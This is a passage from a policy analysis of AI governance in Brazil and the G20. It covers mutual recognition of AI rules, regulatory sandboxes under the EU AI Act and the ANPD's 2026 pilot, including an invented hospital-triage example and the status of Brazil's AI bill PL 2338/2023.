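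A narrower form of mutual recognition would avoid much of the problem. Countries have long had agreements under which laboratories in the exporting country test products against the importing country's rules. In the example, the Chilean assessor would run Brazil's check on race, using Brazilian data, and Brazil would accept the result. The company would deal with one assessor and Brazil would keep its standard. Under Lara and Rossini's broader proposal, G20 members would accept each other's AI regulations and policies as equivalent or compatible.

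### What the brief leaves unspecified

The brief answers Rossini's earlier objection to closed negotiations by calling for civil society and others to take part from the start. It does much less to address her fear that international commitments will block later changes at home. If Brazil tightened its AI law after signing a mutual recognition agreement that included Chile, it would have to withdraw from the agreement, persuade Chile to tighten its law too, or keep accepting Chilean approvals under the weaker rule. Lara and Rossini also don't discuss trade agreements, although a clause protecting source code could obstruct the transparency standards they recommend.

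They do not say who would judge whether two countries' rules are equivalent. For personal data, the European Union decides this for itself, and by late 2024 it had accepted the rules of only two Latin American countries, Argentina and Uruguay. That method gives most of the power to the larger market. A joint committee would be fairer but might deadlock. The European Union's agreement with Mercosur is cautious about financial regulation. Under its services chapter, published on gov.br, a party "may" recognise the other's rules for protecting savers and financial stability, so each government can choose whether to do so.

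Lara and Rossini suggest seeking funding through partnerships with development agencies, international organisations and foundations. They also acknowledge that training programmes will need continued investment from G20 members, but propose no sum or way to share the cost. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement has a firmer arrangement, which lets developing countries make some obligations conditional on receiving assistance. Côte d'Ivoire proposed the same for the WTO's e-commerce talks, but Morosini and colleagues report that the chairs' text of March 2024 left assistance voluntary. Poorer countries might find it equally hard to get guaranteed help with AI rules.

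The brief also doesn't address what happens when one country's standards are stronger than another's. Countries could agree on a common minimum and each remain free to demand more, but a stricter country would then need the right to refuse systems that met only the minimum. If it had to admit them, companies would have little reason to exceed the minimum. Yet refusing them would reduce the savings that make mutual recognition attractive.

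### The G20 and the UN since 2024

In October 2024 the T20 and three other groups that advise the G20 issued a joint declaration calling for interoperability and fair sharing of data and its benefits (IEU Monitoring, 2024). New America's *Bridging the AI Governance Divide* (2024) urged the G20 to close the gap between the countries that shape AI rules and those that do not. Aapti Institute, ODI and Data Privacy Brasil then proposed a "Data20" group within the G20, to start under South Africa's presidency. Data Privacy Brasil's *Exploring Opportunities in the Digital Economy and AI at the G20* argues that such a group would lead to better policies for technologies that depend on large databases. All these proposals came from outside government. The G20 does not appear to have created the task force that Lara and Rossini wanted, or any system of mutual recognition for AI.

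The UN has allowed broader participation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. The UN scheduled the first Dialogue for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, and Data Privacy Brasil planned to attend with partners from the Global South. The organization had hoped that the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in the Global South, would focus on developing countries' priorities and strengthen coordination between them, but it concluded that many of these expectations had not been met.

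The policy network behind Friedman Levy and colleagues' report is even more open. It belongs to the UN's Internet Governance Forum, and anyone can join. Its 2024 drafters included people from Colombia, The Gambia, Ethiopia and Pakistan. But Rossini said in 2019 that the Forum had lost much of its importance once it confirmed that it could not enforce anything. She also said that the officials who attended rarely made the decisions. The new Dialogue cannot make binding rules either. So developing countries have gained a say mainly in forums that cannot make binding rules, while governments still negotiate binding trade agreements largely in private.

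## Regulatory sandboxes and Brazil's AI bill

Lara and Rossini asked G20 governments to support regulatory sandboxes. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited arrangement in which a regulator and an innovator test a new product or practice against the rules. They did not explain how to run one, but Rossini took up that subject in another 2024 brief, *Agile Governance for an Agile Future*, which she wrote with Giovana Carneiro and Thiago Guimarães Moraes for T20 Brasil. The European Union now requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began working with three companies in an AI sandbox in March 2026, while Congress was still debating an AI law.

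### From software to finance to data protection

In programming, a sandbox is a closed environment for running untested code without damaging the rest of a system. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the regulatory version in 2015, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025). A company normally needs a licence to sell financial services, so a start-up benefits if the regulator lets it serve a few customers for a few months without meeting every requirement. The regulator can then learn how the service works before deciding whether to change the rules.

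Data protection authorities have less of that kind to offer, because companies generally don't need a licence from them to handle personal data. They mostly give advice. A company shows officials its design early, and they help it build in safeguards such as collecting less data, an approach called privacy by design. Singapore's deputy data protection commissioner described that country's sandbox as a dialogue about uncertain areas of regulation, with no exemptions, according to Digital Watch's *Sandboxes for Data Governance*.

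An operational sandbox, by contrast, gives people a secure place to work with real or pooled data. A hospital and a university could use one to test whether an algorithm works on their combined patient records. In a regulatory sandbox, they would ask an authority whether they may lawfully use the records that way and what protections they need. Some sandboxes serve both purposes.

The Datasphere Initiative counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide as of January 2025, including 31 national sandboxes specifically for AI. The count includes sandboxes that governments had only announced or were still developing, so it is better evidence of interest in sandboxes than of experience running them.

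### Supervision or relief from the rules

Rossini, Carneiro and Moraes make three recommendations to the G20. The most important is that laws on AI sandboxes should promote supervised, responsible innovation more than relief from rules. They accept that companies need some flexibility to experiment and that a regulator may waive penalties. But they don't expect any country to let a regulator suspend criminal law, and they think a regulator might reasonably refuse to suspend a rule that protects a fundamental right.

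They also want AI sandboxes to build on the experience of data protection authorities. Singapore has run privacy sandboxes since 2017 and the UK since 2019, and some of the projects involved AI. Norway, France and Colombia set up sandboxes specifically for AI. Colombia's is the Latin American precedent, and its regulator's main goal was privacy by design and by default. The brief covers the aims of these programmes more than their results. The main result it mentions is the British regulator's guidance on AI and data protection.

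Finally, they ask G20 countries to cooperate, either in a new G20 forum or through existing ones such as the Datasphere Initiative's Global Sandboxes Forum. They also recommend the ANPD's preparatory research as a model. These suggestions are reasonable, but Rossini and Moraes were not disinterested judges of these examples. Rossini co-founded the Datasphere Initiative, and the ANPD has named Moraes as its coordinator of innovation and research.

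Rossini, Carneiro and Moraes use Article 57 of the EU's AI Act as their main legal model. Under the current text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, companies in a sandbox remain liable for any damage their experiments cause to third parties. However, the authorities do not fine a company for breaching the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and conditions and follows their guidance in good faith. Rossini and her co-authors say this reassures companies that the sandbox is "not a trap", and their summary of the rule still matches the current text.

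Their account of how the EU arrived at it is less accurate. They say that an early draft focused on innovation and that the final version added safeguards, such as the authorities' powers to supervise and correct, and liability to third parties. Article 53 of the European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, already contained both. The promise not to fine was added later, so on these points the negotiations made the sandbox more lenient towards companies.

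The timetable has also changed since the brief. The Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act nine days before that deadline. Member states now have until 2 August 2027, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office set up a sandbox for the whole Union, with priority for start-ups and smaller companies. Article 57 is carefully drafted, but there is therefore little practical experience with it so far.

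### An invented example: emergency triage

In an invented example, a start-up has built software that helps a public hospital in Recife decide which emergency patients to see first. The company enters a sandbox with a six-month plan and a target for the software to recognise at least 90% of urgent cases.

For the first three months, nurses sort patients as usual and do not see the software's ranking. Doctors later judge that 200 of the 2,000 patients were urgent. The software recognised 184 of them, or 92%, which meets the target. But the regulator asks for separate results for returning and new patients. The software recognised 146 of the 150 urgent patients with earlier records (97%), but only 38 of the 50 urgent newcomers (76%). The company has to address this gap before any nurse relies on the ranking.

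In the next three months, nurses see the ranking and can overrule it. Under a rule like Article 57, a patient who still waits too long because of the ranking and is harmed can claim compensation, just as she could outside the sandbox. The regulator does not fine the company as long as it followed the plan and the guidance. The company could lose that protection if it installed a new version of the software halfway through without telling the regulator.

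A sandbox that relaxes rules might instead suspend the requirement that a nurse check each ranking, to test whether the software is safe without that check. Regulators might learn more that way, but patients would bear the risk.

Even the careful version has limits. With only 50 urgent newcomers, the software's true success rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 88%. A fault that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear among 2,000 patients. A hospital in another region, with different patients and records, would need to run its own check.

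### The ANPD's pilot

Brazil's AI sandbox includes a real medical system. The country's data protection authority, the ANPD, opened a consultation on the sandbox in October 2023, using methods from CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, according to ANPD (2023). The consultation received 71 contributions. The ANPD called for applicants on 27 June 2025 and chose Metatext, Synapse AI and IA Greenworld that October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*. Prevvine, a medical AI company, came fourth in the ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/20025*, a tenth of a point behind IA Greenworld, but had replaced it by the time testing started.

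The pilot's legal basis suggests an emphasis on relaxing rules. *Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, identifies that basis as Complementary Law 182 of 2021, Brazil's law on start-ups. A government legal opinion for the ANPD likewise defined a sandbox as an environment for temporarily suspending rules so that companies can launch products with less bureaucracy. But the ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* lists the pilot's aims as responsible innovation, algorithmic transparency and compliance with data protection law, which are closer to what Rossini and her co-authors recommended.

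There are six test cycles. In each full cycle, a company describes its system, a team from the University of São Paulo (USP) tests it, and the company receives an opinion on what to improve. The first cycle, which began on 18 March 2026, was only preparatory. The USP team used it to design forms, connect computers and plan tests. For Prevvine, the team planned to have five health professionals from different parts of Brazil each write 30 prompts and assess the answers. Metatext, which makes security software for AI agents, had to narrow its project to take part. Its tests now focus on transparency and whether banking customers' data is really anonymous.

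*Brazil's ANPD keeps Synapse in AI sandbox despite scoring 45 of 100* (Rijo, 2026) describes a scoring system that the team based on UNESCO recommendations. It awards up to 20 points for human dignity and fundamental rights, 15 each for accountability, impact assessment, fairness and transparency, and 10 each for security and proportionality. The companies scored themselves in the first cycle, and when outside specialists did the scoring in the second, Prevvine's score fell from 89 to 60.

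The reviewers also rejected Prevvine's description of one of its procedures as anonymisation. They classed it as pseudonymisation, which means that someone with additional information could still link the data to a person. Brazil's data protection law does not generally apply to anonymous data but applies in full to pseudonymised data. A company that mistook pseudonymised data for anonymous data could therefore handle patients' records without the protections the law requires. The reviewers' finding is good evidence for the brief's view that supervision can uncover problems early.

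Synapse, whose software manages passenger flows on railways, scored 45, below the stated minimum of 50 for continuing, but the ANPD let it stay on conditions. The decision is defensible, because a sandbox exists partly to help companies fix weak systems, and expelling Synapse would have ended the supervision. But a minimum score has little force if a company can miss it and stay. The later cycles will show whether the conditions were strict.

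### Capture, cost, secrecy and evidence

A place in a sandbox is good publicity for a company. Officials who meet the same few companies for months may also come to see problems as the companies do. Rossini, Carneiro and Moraes do not discuss this danger, and they list closer relationships between regulators and industry as a benefit. They want affected communities to take part, which could counter the companies' influence, but they do not say who would represent those communities or what power they would have.

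The Datasphere Initiative found that civil society and academics are often absent from AI sandboxes. Brazil's pilot does include academics, and Prevvine's lower score suggests that they are willing to disagree with a participant. However, the meeting schedule in the ANPD's first report lists companies, officials and university staff, but no patients' or passengers' groups. The USP team may also be connected to the people behind the brief, since the ANPD lists a Giovana Carneiro among the team's researchers on regulation and Rossini has a co-author of that name.

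The staff and time a sandbox requires are a serious problem for small regulators. Rijo reports that the ANPD's pilot involves an eight-member commission, a three-person supervision team, the USP centre, two international consultants and five medical collaborators for three companies. Nearly two and a half years passed between the public consultation and the first cycle. The ANPD also planned 20 inspections of AI systems for 2026 and 2027, and staff who work on the sandbox are not available for those.

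Rossini, Carneiro and Moraes acknowledge that sandboxes take a lot of time and effort, and propose sharing experience across borders in response. This would help a small authority avoid design mistakes, but the authority would still need people to examine each system, and the brief does not suggest how to pay them. Regulators' lack of money and expertise also came up in the discussion that Digital Watch's *WS #35 Unlocking sandboxes for people and the planet* summarises. For a very small authority, published guidance and a few well-chosen inspections may be a better use of the budget.

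The brief's best reply is on secrecy. It treats a lack of transparency as an important risk and recommends public reports that leave out trade secrets. To show that this is possible, it cites the British and Norwegian regulators, which have regularly published such reports. Those reports may still reveal too little, since a regulator could leave out everything embarrassing. The ANPD's second report is a stronger example because it names a company that scored below the minimum and gives its score.

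The evidence that sandboxes help is weaker. The brief predicts that they will reduce risk, educate regulators and make compliance easier, but cites no comparison between companies that took part and similar ones that did not. Such a comparison would be difficult because careful companies may be more likely to apply. The brief mentions that the Datasphere Initiative was working on an evaluation framework, and according to Digital Watch's summary, the discussion also favoured external evaluation.

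Brazil's outside scores could serve as a baseline for the remaining cycles. Prevvine's first score is unsuitable because the later drop reflects a change of examiner and does not mean the product got worse. If the score now rises, that will show improvement by the framework's standards, but not whether Prevvine would have improved anyway or whether patients are safer.

### The AI bill

The ANPD started its sandbox without an AI law, as TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* points out. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the proposed law, PL 2338/2023, in May 2023 after a commission of jurists had prepared a draft. The Senate passed a heavily revised version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

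The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk. It bans those classed as excessive risk, such as systems that manipulate people into harming themselves or others. High-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, health and criminal justice, are legal but subject to extra requirements, such as an impact assessment. Other systems face lighter requirements.

The bill would give people the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system and the right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request human review. The triage software in the invented example would probably count as high-risk. A patient could ask a person to review her ranking, although in an emergency room this would help only if a nurse could change it at once. The ANPD would coordinate oversight, while regulators for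 health, telecoms and other sectors would keep authority over their own fields. Fines could reach R$50 million per violation, or 2% of a company's revenue.

Rossini's documented criticism of the bill, made jointly with Carneiro and Moraes, appears in a short passage and a footnote of the sandbox brief. They objected that the version then before the Senate did not define regulatory sandboxes or give enough detail on how to run them. They thought it lacked the rules and safeguards of the EU's AI Act, and feared that countries with different definitions would end up with very different sandboxes.

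They were right about the definition, but the 2023 text had more substance than they acknowledged. Under Articles 38 to 41, applicants had to submit a project explaining its innovation and benefits, with a plan for the end of the authorisation. The authority could limit or stop a sandbox to protect fundamental rights, consumers or personal data. Companies also remained liable for damage to third parties, in wording that closely follows the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Compared with Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the text mainly lacked a rule on fines.

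Brazil's 2021 law on start-ups, which the brief does not mention, already included a general definition of sandboxes as a set of special simplified conditions for companies with temporary authorisation. Its emphasis on simplification supports the brief's case for a separate definition that puts supervision first.

The Senate's 2024 version improved the bill's provisions on sandboxes by naming the ANPD as coordinator, whereas the original left the government to choose the supervisory authority. It still leaves much of the procedure for sandboxes to later regulation. This lets the ANPD use what it learns from the pilot, but a future regulator could also turn sandboxes back into a way around the rules. A short clause on liability, the conditions for waiving fines and the duty to publish results would reduce that risk without setting every detail in law.

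Critics have asked for clearer terms in the bill's sandbox provisions and elsewhere. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) proposed defining vulnerable groups and warned that leaving the term undefined could cause problems of interpretation.

The Chamber could still make such changes. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were drafting their text and that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still promoting the bill during the campaign (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026). On 1 October it remained under discussion in the Chamber, with 37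 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). If the deputies amend the bill, the Senate must vote on their changes before it can go to the president.
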